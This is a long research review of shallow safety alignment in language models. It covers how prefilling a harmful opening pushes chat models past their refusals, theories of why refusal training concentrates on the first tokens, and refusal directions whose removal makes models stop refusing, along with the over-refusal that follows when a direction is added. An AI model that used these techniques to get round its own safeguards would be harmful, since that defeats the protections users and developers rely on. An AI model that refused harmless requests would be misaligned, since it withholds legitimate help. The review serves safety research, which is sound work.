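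For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. A shallowly aligned model would show this pattern, with large changes at the start of an answer, like the shift from mostly "Sure" to mostly "Sorry" in the earlier toy model, and only slight changes after that.

The choice of text matters because the divergence would probably have fallen anyway on the chat models' own refusals, which a base model also continues once they have begun. In the middle of a harmful answer, though, a deeply aligned model should give a high probability to words that break off the answer, while a base model should not. The divergence should therefore have stayed high, but it fell.

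Still, the curve is limited evidence about refusal, because KL divergence counts every change in the predictions, including changes unrelated to safety. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) found the same decline when comparing chat and base models over 1,000 varied instructions. Each added token narrows what can sensibly come next, so any two competent models may agree more as a text goes on. The curve shows where the predictions changed most, but a claim about safety also requires testing what the chat model does after a bad start.

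### Starting partway through a harmful answer

For that test, Qi and colleagues began the chat model's answer with the first few tokens of a harmful answer and let the model continue. The share of harmful results from Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from near zero to 42.1% with 5 tokens, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. The rates for both chat models rose quickly from near zero to over 50%.

This is the most direct of their results, because the experiment changes only the start of the answer and then measures how the chat model behaves. The first 5 tokens account for most of the rise, and the next 35 add only 15 points. The model had the request in its context throughout, so if refusal depended mainly on the request, a few words in the answer shouldn't have made so much difference.

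However, safety training may still have some effect later in an answer. With 40 tokens in place, 43% of the results still didn't count as harmful. GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted only the 5s as harmful, so the 43% could include feeble attempts and harmful answers that earned a 4, as well as late refusals.

The harmful openings also came from a different model. Llama-2-7B-Chat would almost never write them itself, so the test measures how it behaves in a situation its training hardly covered. The result matters when someone can control how an answer starts, but it doesn't measure how often a model answers harmful requests in ordinary conversation, where the chat models refused nearly all of them.

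All of these results come from two models with about 7 billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024. The researchers chose them because their safety training seemed closest to that of the leading proprietary models. It is therefore reasonable to guess that the proprietary models behave similarly, but the experiments didn't test them. The judge, GPT-4, is another source of error. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn that a judge model's verdict can change with an answer's style even when the substance stays the same, and that refusals often differ in format from other answers. If GPT-4 gave any credit for an opening apology, the base models' low rates would be partly an artefact of the judging.

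In their survey, Ulurmak and Kurban accept that in the models and settings Qi and colleagues studied, safety behaviour was concentrated in the first tokens. They treat this as a hypothesis about those models, and say it doesn't establish that every aligned model has the same shallow structure or that the opening tokens explain every jailbreak. Their caution seems right, because the tests with supplied openings covered only two models of one size and can't show how common the dependence is. The tests do show a real dependence in those two models, and the jump from near zero to 42% is too large to be explained by judging errors.

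### An older claim about style and knowledge

The idea that fine-tuning changes only the surface of a model predates this work. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in its first stage of training, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people.

If that is true, a small number of good examples should be enough. They fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens, without reinforcement learning. On 300 test prompts, people rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. Against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, the figure was 65%. The new model also tended to beat a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

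Good results from few examples are only indirect support, since they don't show what changed inside the model. To look for the change itself, Lin and colleagues had a chat model write an answer, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's token. For Llama 2, that token was the base model's top-ranked token at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%.

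The two models mostly agreed on the words that carried information. In the answer to a question about dogs, the base model also ranked "Chihuahua" first, along with the details of the breed's weight and length. The words whose ranking changed were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", and they included words used in refusals, such as "cannot" and "sorry". Lin and colleagues also showed that, in their own evaluation, a base model prompted with three fixed examples and a set of instructions could perform about as well as some fine-tuned models.

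Counting tokens can understate the importance of refusal. One of Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals was 325 tokens long. If training had changed the choice of only the first two, agreement by this method would still be above 99% of positions, even though those two tokens had turned a harmful answer into a harmless one.

The hypothesis also explains refusal less well than it explains style. Zhou and colleagues included 13 training examples in which the assistant declined all or part of a request. Their model gave safe answers to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It refused some requests outright, such as one for a celebrity's address, but was more likely to fail when the malicious intent was implicit. The model apparently learned the form of a refusal from 13 examples but did not reliably learn when to refuse, though 30 prompts is a very small test.

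The safety claim is therefore separate from the superficial alignment hypothesis, which concerns where a model's knowledge comes from. Shallow safety alignment concerns what a model does once a harmful answer has begun. A model could gain all its knowledge in its first stage of training and still be able to break off a harmful answer at any point, so it would fit the hypothesis and also have deep safety alignment. Fine-tuning that leaves the base model's knowledge intact is convenient when a user asks about dogs, but it also leaves that knowledge available for a harmful request if the opening words of the answer fail to block it.

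Researchers still disagree about the broader hypothesis, partly because its terms are vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that nobody had precisely defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". Supporters also cite different kinds of evidence: that a few examples are enough, that training need change only a few weights, or that a prompt can replace training. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that such studies show that superficial methods work to some degree, but don't measure how much of alignment is superficial. The claim about safety is easier to check because it predicts a particular behaviour after a particular kind of opening.

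### Newer models and models that reason first

The pattern partly holds in newer models. Comparing a chat model with its base model requires token probabilities from both, which companies don't usually provide for their largest models. The replications therefore use open models, and most of the evidence on reasoning models comes from those with 7 to 20 billion parameters.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. At each position, it counted the tokens to which the base model assigned a higher probability than the chat model did. In harmful contexts, it found about 45 such tokens over the first three positions and 35 from the fifteenth onwards. In harmless contexts, it found 30 and 25. The paper takes the decline as confirmation of shallow alignment, but the decline is fairly gentle. The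 two models also come from different releases, and most of these tokens were punctuation and formatting.

Diffusion language models can fill in the tokens of an answer in any order instead of from left to right. *A2D* (2025) adapted the KL test to them and found that, for several orders of generation, the divergence between the safety-trained model and its base was again strongest in the early steps and then decayed. So the divergence seems to be concentrated in the tokens the model generates first, even when they aren't at the start of the answer.

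Reasoning models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so the decision to refuse could form anywhere in that chain. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) looked for that point in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*. They gave 1,946 prompts to four open models, generated five chains of reasoning for each prompt, and sampled five answers from each chain. Answers that followed the same chain varied much less than answers to the same prompt that followed different chains. The outcome therefore depends on the reasoning as well as the prompt.

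They then chose prompts where the reasoning made the most difference, kept the first sentence of that reasoning, then the first two, and so on, and had the model write the rest afresh each time. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence often decided the outcome. For one request about identity theft, an opening that treated the question as a puzzle led to almost full compliance, with an average score of 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, while an opening that described the question as coming from someone else led to a refusal in all 15 attempts. A second model trained on reasoning from the same source behaved in much the same way.

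This closely matches the original finding, except that the opening of the reasoning takes the place of the opening of the answer. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the outcome settled more gradually. OpenAI trained this model to reason about safety rules, whereas the DeepSeek model has no documented safety training of its own. This difference in training may explain the different results, but it is hard to be sure with only one model of each kind.

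Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found signs of an even earlier decision. They trained a simple classifier on four reasoning models' activations at the first token of reasoning to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. Its AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95, where guessing would give 0.5. A classifier given only the text of that token did little better than guessing. The signal in the activations was weak through most of the user's prompt and rose sharply near the end of the prompt, so it had largely formed before the models wrote anything.

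The researchers also cut chains of reasoning short after the first 20% and sampled eight final answers from each. If a share $q$ of the eight are refusals, they measured the disagreement as

$$4q(1-q)$$

This is 0 when all eight agree, 0.44 when they split seven to one, and 1 when they split evenly. The average was below 0.2 for every model, so the first fifth of the reasoning usually determined the outcome. Turning the reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts. It didn't make any model better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

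These results don't necessarily conflict with the gradual pattern in GPT-OSS-20B, which both teams tested. Ri and colleagues averaged over all their prompts, and they acknowledge that many requests are clear enough to settle at once. Yamaguchi and colleagues deliberately picked contested ones. But an early signal in the activations suggests that a refusal prefix often carries out a decision the model has already reached from the prompt. The tests on Llama and Gemma show that such a decision is fragile, since a few contrary words in the answer can override it.

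Some reasoning models fail at a different point. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) applied a similar classifier to several reasoning models with incomplete safety training. The signs of refusal lasted beyond the first tokens and through the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the fixed tokens that close the reasoning, just before the visible answer.

Training can also change which short stretch of text the rest of an answer depends on, from a stock apology to an explicit decision. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to assess the user's intent, write down a decision to comply or refuse, and only then reply. The trained and untrained models diverged throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision, and progressively less during the reply. When the researchers forced the decision to be a refusal, the reply was safe every time,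 even before this training.

In *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains a model to reason about safety, the divergence stayed high throughout answers to safety prompts and low in answers to general ones. Concentration in the first few tokens therefore results from particular training methods. But high divergence late in an answer shows only that training changed the predictions there. A separate test is needed to show whether the model would still refuse after a harmful start.

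## Why does training concentrate on those first words?

In the two chat models that Qi and colleagues measured, most of the change from training was in the first few tokens of an answer. The usual training objectives don't require this. In supervised fine-tuning, a 325-token refusal adds 325 equally weighted terms to the loss, and in RLHF, one score covers the whole answer. Explanations for the concentration range from simple observations about the training data to theorems, and they cover different training methods.

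### Missing examples and missing samples

Qi and colleagues point out that SFT trains a model to imitate human answers, and people don't naturally write an answer that starts helping with a crime and then refuses. If every example answer to a harmful request refuses from its first word, no term in the loss covers what should follow a harmful opening. Training then affects that case only indirectly, through the weights the model uses for all text.

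Constitutional AI nearly produced the missing kind of text, but the researchers fine-tuned the model only on the harmless rewrites and left the harmful first drafts out of the training examples.

Preference pairs contain harmful answers as the lower-ranked ones, but a model may be able to tell the two answers apart from their opening words. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues cut off the answers in preference data at various points and trained reward models and DPO models on what was left. They concluded that the signal distinguishing preferred answers often lies in the early tokens. Their finding concerns preferences in general. The effect is probably stronger for refusals, because if one answer begins "I can't help with that" and the other begins "Sure, first", the opening usually shows which one the labeller chose.

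Reinforcement learning has a different gap. The reward model scores answers that the model in training has written, so the model can learn what to do after a harmful opening only if it sometimes produces one. Suppose 99% of its answers to harmful requests open with a refusal. A thousand samples then contain about ten harmful openings. If the model turns back to a refusal after 2% of these, the expected number of such recoveries is only 0.2, and the chance that the sample contains none is

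$$0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$$

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more common, but in this case there is usually no example of the right behaviour to score.

The shortage gets worse as training succeeds. Once 99.9% of answers open with a refusal, a thousand samples contain about one harmful opening. Qi and colleagues therefore describe the refusal prefix as a shortcut that training hardly ever penalises. Their argument is weaker early in training, when the model may still produce plenty of harmful openings, so something else has to explain why it learns so little from them.

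### Why predictable tokens contribute little

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, published in June 2026, gives a mathematical argument that a base model has little to learn from the later tokens of a refusal, even though training covers them. Once an answer has begun with "I cannot", the model already predicts the rest of the refusal.

The paper calls this property autoregressive consistency. A base model has it on a set of answers if, for any small number $\varepsilon$, there is a position $t_c$ after which the model always gives the actual next token a probability above $1-\varepsilon$:

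$$p_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_{:t}) > 1 - \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } t > t_c$$

Here $y_{:t}$ is the first $t$ tokens of the answer. Computer code nearly meets this condition because its syntax leaves few choices. The paper assumes that the refusals and harmful answers in safety data meet it too.

The next step concerns how a model produces probabilities. It first calculates a number called a logit, $z_i$, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

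$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A small change in a token's logit changes its own probability at the rate $p_i(1-p_i)$ and the probability of another token $j$ at the rate $-p_i p_j$. When one token has nearly all the probability, all these rates are close to zero. If $A$ is the table of rates for every pair of tokens, the sum of its squared entries satisfies

$$\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^2 \le \sum_i p_i(1-p_i) = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2 \le 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^2 < 2\varepsilon$$

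The first inequality holds because the eigenvalues of $A$ all lie between 0 and 1, so squaring them cannot increase their sum. If two tokens have probabilities 0.95 and 0.05, each of the four entries of $A$ has an absolute value of 0.0475, and their squares add up to about 0.009, well under the limit of 0.1. If both probabilities are 0.5, the squares add up to 0.25.

The model's weights affect the probabilities only through the logits. If a change in the weights moves the logits at a rate of at most $C$, it moves the probabilities after $t_c$ at a rate of at most $C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, so late predictions are hard to shift.

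They also do little to shift the weights. The gradient of a loss measures how fast the loss changes with each weight, and training moves the weights in proportion to it. For the SFT loss at one position, the gradient with respect to the correct token's logit is $p-1$, where $p$ is that token's current probability. Suppose the first token of a refusal has a probability of 0.02 in the base model and a later token has 0.95:

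| Token | Probability | Loss | Gradient on its logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First refusal token | 0.02 | 3.91 | −0.98 |
| Later refusal token | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

Training raises the first token's logit with about twenty times the force, and as the later token approaches certainty, its gradient goes to zero.

DPO works in a similar way. For a refusal $r$ and a harmful answer $h$, the gradient of its loss is

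$$-\beta\, \sigma(-\beta k) \left( \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(r_t \mid x, r_{<t}) - \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(h_t \mid x, h_{<t}) \right)$$

where $k$ measures how much more the refusal's log-probability has risen than the harmful answer's since training began. The factor in front is the same for every token, so predictable tokens again contribute little. This applies to the harmful answer as well as the refusal, which helps to explain why DPO might produce shallow refusals even though its data contain harmful openings.

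The theorem extends this from one update to many. Each update changes the late predictions only slightly, so they remain nearly certain and the next update changes them only slightly too. At the end of training, the model's predictions after $t_c$ are still close to the base model's.

When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful answers, the loss and its gradient were much larger over the first few tokens than over later ones, which fits the general mechanism. The unexpected tokens here were the ones that replaced the refusal.

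### How much of the theorem survives

The theorem's main assumption doesn't hold literally. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* reports the average probability that base Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave each next token in refusals and harmful answers to 256 harmful instructions. This probability rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5. The paper calls this a "soft" version of the assumption and argues that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings would be acceptable.

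That is a reasonable description of language, but it means the bound rules nothing out. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, then $2\varepsilon$ is 1, a limit that every possible set of probabilities satisfies. The average gradient on the correct token's logit would be −0.5, which is about half the first token's gradient in the example above, rather than a twentieth of it.

A refusal also has many more late tokens than early ones. If a 325-token refusal had 324 later tokens, each with probability 0.95, the sizes of their gradients would add up to 16.2, compared with 0.98 for the first token. These gradients wouldn't all push the weights in the same direction, since they concern different words in different contexts, but the theorem's limit on the late gradient grows with the number of late tokens. To keep that limit below $C$ for 324 tokens, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about five in a million.

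The proof also limits the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates, so it covers only training that moves the weights a short distance. Longer training could behave differently, especially with DPO. If training pushed a harmful token's probability down from 0.95 to 0.5, the gradient on that token's logit would become ten times as large, before accounting for the reduction from the factor that multiplies it. The theorem covers only SFT and DPO, not the PPO stage of RLHF.

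A weaker claim still holds despite these objections. The base model usually gives the first tokens of a refusal the lowest probability, so they change fastest. Later tokens change less because the base model already gives them a higher probability. This can explain why the change shrinks over the course of an answer, but not why it would stop.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, give a less formal account that covers SFT, RLHF and DPO. They argue that the training signal weakens with position because early tokens have shorter chains of dependence and because they influence every later prediction. They don't prove either point, and the first is doubtful, since a transformer (the kind of network these models use) passes every token through the same number of layers. Their evidence is that the KL divergence between safety-trained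 and base versions of Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 1.8 early in an answer to 0.5 later. All the competing explanations predict a decline like this, so it doesn't favour any of them. But the later divergence is still well above zero, which fits a training signal that weakens gradually better than one that stops completely.

### When the opening settles the outcome

Reinforcement learning needs a separate argument because it scores whole answers. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, starts with a function that gives each complete answer a harm score from 0 to 1. Training minimises the average harm plus a KL penalty. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm once the first $t$ tokens are in place, averaged over all the ways the model might finish the answer. Young proves that the choice of token $t$ contributes to the gradient of average harm only through

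$$\text{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)$$

averaged over the possible text before it. Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together. If every possible next token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and training gets no signal from that choice. Young calls the point after which nothing more affects the harm score the harm horizon.

Take the model that opens harmfully in 1% of its answers and turns back in 2% of those, and suppose it turns back at token 20. A completed harmful answer scores 1 and a refusal scores 0. For a choice between two options with probabilities $q$ and $1-q$, the gradient on the logit that separates them is $q(1-q)$ times the difference in expected harm. For the opening, this gives

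$$0.01 \times 0.99 \times 0.98 \approx 0.0097$$

The model faces the choice at token 20 in only 1% of its answers, so the gradient there is

$$0.01 \times 0.02 \times 0.98 \approx 0.0002$$

Training therefore pushes about fifty times harder on the opening. If the model already turned back half the time, the two figures would be 0.0050 and 0.0025. If it never turned back, the second figure would be exactly zero, no matter how long training lasted.

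In the example, training concentrates on the first words because harmful openings are rare and the model almost never switches to a refusal after one. The rarity seems more important for Llama-2-7B-Chat, because its answers were not always judged harmful when Qi and colleagues supplied a harmful opening, though some of the answers not judged harmful may have been weak attempts to comply.

Young's theorem shows that standard training applies no direct pressure towards recovery, but it does not rule out recovery as a side effect. It therefore does not establish Young's conclusion that such training cannot produce deep alignment, however well developers carry it out. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so training the opening also shifts later predictions. Young acknowledges this and shows that these shifts are unrelated to harm beyond the horizon, but that is true by definition,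 because harm no longer varies there. If a shift made the model turn back more often, the opening would no longer settle the outcome and the horizon would move.

To check this experimentally, researchers would need to measure both the divergence between the trained and base models' predictions and the probability of refusal at several positions. Young predicts that after a harmful start, the trained model's late predictions will differ somewhat from the base model's, but that it will be no more likely to refuse.

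The analysis also treats harm as known, while RLHF uses a reward model's estimate of it. If the reward model had learned to score answers mainly by their opening words, an answer's score would be fixed early, even if the real harm depended on what came later. The harm horizon could then depend partly on the preference data.

### Does the KL penalty make refusals shallower?

RLHF and DPO both penalise departures from an earlier model. If a new opening is enough to earn the reward, any further change has a cost and no benefit, so the penalty might favour the smallest sufficient change. Young gives some support for this. When training has settled, the divergence from the base model at position $t$ is at most of the order of

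$$\lambda^2 I_t$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on harm and $I_t$ is the variance in expected harm that comes from the choice of token $t$. Tokens that make no difference to harm would stay close to the base model's predictions, which matches the measured decline in KL divergence. However, this result assumes that $\lambda$ is small and that training can adjust each position separately. Refusal training is not a small change, since it took Llama-2-7B from answering most harmful test requests to answering none.

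The exact solution in the DPO paper, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, points the other way. The same rule applies to the rest of an answer after any given opening. Suppose that after a harmful opening the reference model turns back 2% of the time, that turning back raises the reward by 1, and that $\beta$ is 0.1. The best model would turn back with a probability of

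$$\frac{0.02\, e^{10}}{0.02\, e^{10} + 0.98} \approx 0.998$$

The rarity of harmful openings doesn't affect this answer, because it reduces the penalty for the change and the benefit in the same proportion. If the reward model scored both continuations equally, the factor would cancel and the best model would turn back 2% of the time, as the reference model does.

These figures come from the formula, not an experiment. They suggest that the penalty keeps late predictions in place when changing them wouldn't raise the reward, but doesn't prevent late refusals when they would raise it. If a reward model does score late refusals higher and the trained model still doesn't produce them, the likelier reason is that training included too few harmful openings to get near the best solution.

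Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, regard the penalty as a direct cause of weak safety training. Since the solution multiplies the reference model's probabilities, any harmful answer that the reference model could give keeps some probability. For harmful prompts, they therefore gave the reference model an added instruction to respond in a way that met ethical standards, while the model in training received only the original prompt.

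With DPO, this change lowered the average attack success rate from 42.0% to 37.0% on HarmBench, and from 28.4% to 20.9% on 100 prompts from AdvBench, another set of harmful requests. Each average covers 11 test methods, including making the request directly. A general helpfulness score fell slightly, from 6.8 to 6.6. The choice of reference therefore affects safety, but the success rates remained high. The experiment didn't measure where in an answer the predictions had changed, so it doesn't show that the usual penalty makes refusals shallow.

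### Why some chance of harm remains

Su and colleagues also claim, more broadly, that preference training cannot prevent jailbreaks under assumptions they consider reasonable. They divide a prompt into a concept (what it asks about) and a query (the wording around it). They first show that a model that fits its original training text well will reproduce harmful material from that text. They then ask whether someone can still get that material from the model after preference training by changing only the query.

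They assume that the concept alone determines which answers are possible, while the query affects how likely each one is. They also assume that nearly all the model's possible answers are meaningful, that preference training leaves harmful ones among them, and that an attacker can find a query that shifts the answer probabilities towards harm by up to a distance $\varepsilon$. A jailbreak succeeds if the total probability of harmful answers reaches a threshold $p$. With $p = 0.001$, the attacker would need about 1,000 attempts on average to get one harmful answer.

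For a harmful concept with $n$ possible answers, the attacker finds a jailbreak with a probability of at least

$$1 - \gamma_s\big(1 - \Phi(a + \varepsilon\sqrt{n-1})\big)$$

Here $\Phi(v)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $v$. The number $a$ is larger when more of the possible answers are harmful. The factor $\gamma_s$ describes how heavily training concentrates models in the region that the attacker cannot shift into harm, compared with an even spread over all possible sets of probabilities.

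If $\gamma_s$ is 10 and the sum inside $\Phi$ is 3, the attacker succeeds at least 98.7% of the time. If $\gamma_s$ is 1,000 instead, the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. A large number of possible answers helps the attacker. With 10,000 of them, a shift of only 0.02 adds 2 to the sum. Su and colleagues argue that harmful answers can take so many forms that people could never write enough safe examples to match them.

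The proof assumes much of its conclusion, since it takes for granted that harmful answers survive training and that an attacker can make them more likely. Su and colleagues defend the first assumption with the KL formula and with earlier experiments that extracted harmful answers from trained models by changing only how the program draws tokens. However, they accept that training can push the probability of such answers close to zero, and a harmful answer that appears once in a billion attempts is little use to an attacker. They also leave out multi-turn conversations and classify each concept as harmful or harmless, although this can depend on context.

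The theorem doesn't depend on the order of tokens in an answer, so it applies to deep refusals as well as shallow ones. Deeper refusals could make harmful answers much rarer but, under these assumptions, could not eliminate them.

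## How is refusal represented inside the model?

Ri and colleagues could often predict a refusal from a reasoning model's activations before the model had written anything, so some pattern in the activations reflects the decision. Other researchers have looked for this pattern in chat models and changed it while the models were running to test whether it causes refusals or only accompanies them.

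### Directions in a model's activations

As a chat model processes a prompt, it keeps a list of numbers for each token, called activations, and updates the list at every layer. Just as a list of two numbers gives a point on a flat sheet, a list of 5,120 numbers, the length used in the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, gives a point in a space with 5,120 dimensions. Many researchers think that models represent concepts as directions in this space, so that a prompt with more of some property lies further along the corresponding direction.

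The usual way to find such a direction is to subtract one average from another, a method called difference-in-means. Suppose a model had only two numbers per token. Two harmful requests produce the activations (4, 4) and (6, 4), with a mean of (5, 4), and two harmless ones produce (1, 1) and (3, −1), with a mean of (2, 0). The difference is

$$r = (5, 4) - (2, 0) = (3, 4)$$

which has a length of 5. Dividing by the length gives $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$, a direction with a length of 1. A request's score along this direction comes from multiplying the matching numbers and adding up. The harmful request at (6, 4) scores $0.6 \times 6 + 0.8 \times 4 = 6.8$, and the harmless one at (3, −1) scores 1.

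So far this shows only that the two sets of prompts differ. To test for cause, researchers change the score and watch what the model does. Adding $r$ to the harmless request at (1, 1) moves it to (4, 5) and raises its score from 1.4 to 6.4, about as high as a harmful request's. Removing the direction from the harmful request at (6, 4) gives

$$(6, 4) - 6.8 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.92, -1.44)$$

which scores 0, while the part of the activation at right angles to $\hat{r}$ stays the same. If the model refuses after the addition, or complies after the removal, the direction affects refusal.

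Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. In 5,120 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so even a cosine of 0.1 is larger than chance would likely produce.

### One direction in 13 chat models

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. Developers had trained some with preference data and others only by fine-tuning. For each model, the researchers averaged the activations for 128 harmful instructions from four public test sets and for 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. They took the activations at the markers between the user's message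 and the model's answer.

This produced one candidate direction for each combination of layer and marker. The researchers chose among the candidates using another 32 prompts of each kind, looking for a direction that strongly affected refusal and changed little else.

They then tested the chosen direction on 100 new harmful instructions. Llama 3 8B normally refused 95% of them. With the direction removed throughout the model, it refused 1%, and the share of its answers that a safety classifier judged safe fell from 97% to 15%. Some safe answers were not refusals. For example, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, a Llama 3 model without the direction explained that the Earth is round. Refusals also fell in the other models. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

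Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal. The effect of removing it was fairly specific. Scores on most general tests changed by less than a point on average, though accuracy on TruthfulQA fell in every model, perhaps because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to subjects that models refuse. Without the direction, Llama 3 8B could still write a standard refusal sentence when asked to repeat it, so the removal did not simply block certain phrases.

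The claim that refusal requires this direction needs a qualification. On a second set of 159 harmful requests, Llama 2 70B with the direction removed gave harmful answers to 62.9%, but to only 4.4% when it also had Meta's original system prompt, which tells it to be safe. Something other than this direction must have been preventing harmful answers. The same system prompt made little difference to two Qwen models, so the direction's importance varies between model families.

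The method also can't show what the direction represents. The models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so a direction that separates the two sets could represent refusal, harm, or both. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged this and used "refusal direction" only to describe the direction's effect.

### Families of directions

Subtracting two averages gives only one direction per layer and token, so it can't show whether there are others. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead searched for directions by their effects. They started from a random direction and adjusted it step by step until adding it caused refusals and removing it prevented them while leaving answers to harmless prompts almost unchanged. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, the resulting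 directions affected refusal about as strongly as the difference in means, or more strongly, and the drop in TruthfulQA scores was about 40% smaller on average.

The researchers then looked for whole families of directions. They searched for several directions $b_1, \ldots, b_N$ at right angles to one another such that every combination

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \cdots + \lambda_N b_N, \quad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

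also controlled refusal. Such a family is called a cone. If $b_1$ points right and $b_2$ points up, the cone contains every direction between right and up. To test each cone, the researchers sampled 256 directions from it. They report cones of up to five dimensions in all the models, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as they added dimensions, especially in small models. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, performance dropped considerably beyond four.

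Two directions at right angles can still affect each other, because later layers mix them. Suppose an activation scores 3 along one direction and 2 along another, and the next layer raises the second score by the amount the first exceeds 1. The second score becomes 4, but it stays at 2 if researchers remove the first direction beforehand. Wollschläger and colleagues found this interference in practice, so they set a stricter test, in which removing either direction must not change how strongly the other appears at any layer.

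Several directions passed this test and still affected refusal, though each new one affected it less than the last. In the small Gemma 2 model, removing four or more of them together reduced refusal more than removing the difference-in-means direction did.

This conflicts with the idea that refusal has only one direction, but not with the earlier measurements. Suppose a model refuses whenever three independent signals add up to more than 5, and a harmful request sets each signal to 2. The total is 6, and removing any one signal lowers it to 4, so the model complies. Adding 6 to any one signal would make the model refuse a request that sets all three to zero. Each signal would look necessary and sufficient when tested separately, even though the decision depends on all three.

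The search chooses directions for their effect, so it shows that the model can be pushed along them, but the model may never use them on real prompts. Wollschläger and colleagues found that specially constructed prompts could lower the strength of one of their independent directions, so that direction at least responds to input. They also trained all the directions to produce the same example answers, which they generated with the difference-in-means direction, and this could have limited how different the directions were.

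### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, February 2026) compared 11 categories of refusal. Some concerned safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes. In others, the request lacked information, asked for something the model couldn't do, or treated the model as a person. One used prompts from *XSTest* to study over-refusal. For each category, the researchers calculated a difference-in-means direction in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, using 32 prompts that called for a refusal and 32 that didn't.

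In Gemma, directions from different categories typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles. Directions calculated from different samples of the same category had cosines of about 0.96 to 0.99, so the differences between categories weren't just noise from small samples.

Yet adding any of the directions had much the same effect. The test used 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that each unmodified model refused exactly half of each group. Whichever direction was added, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones. Joad and colleagues compare this to turning a single control knob.

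Differences between directions are hard to see when a model refuses almost everything. The researchers also tried weaker settings and found a similar trade-off, with some exceptions. One exception was in Qwen, where the direction for incomplete requests had essentially no effect, leaving the refusal rates at 50% and 47%.

The directions differed more in the kind of refusal they produced. The researchers asked the model how to steal money from an old lady. When they added the direction for questions that treat the model as a person, it replied that it was an AI and wasn't capable of stealing. When they added the direction for crime, it replied that stealing was wrong. In Gemma, all the refusals that a judge model examined for the first direction cited the model's limitations, while 88% of those for the crime direction cited safety or ethics. The pattern was weaker in the other two models.

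Removing directions gave a different result from adding them. These are the percentages of normally refused prompts, from all the categories together, that the models stopped refusing:

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Help with crimes | 48.3 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| Over-refusal | 73.5 | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| Treating the model as a person | 1.3 | 19.5 | 0.4 |
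| Mixture of all 11 categories | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

To explain this, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break an activation down into a few features from a large learned set. They found a small core of features shared by all 11 categories and many others specific to one or a few.

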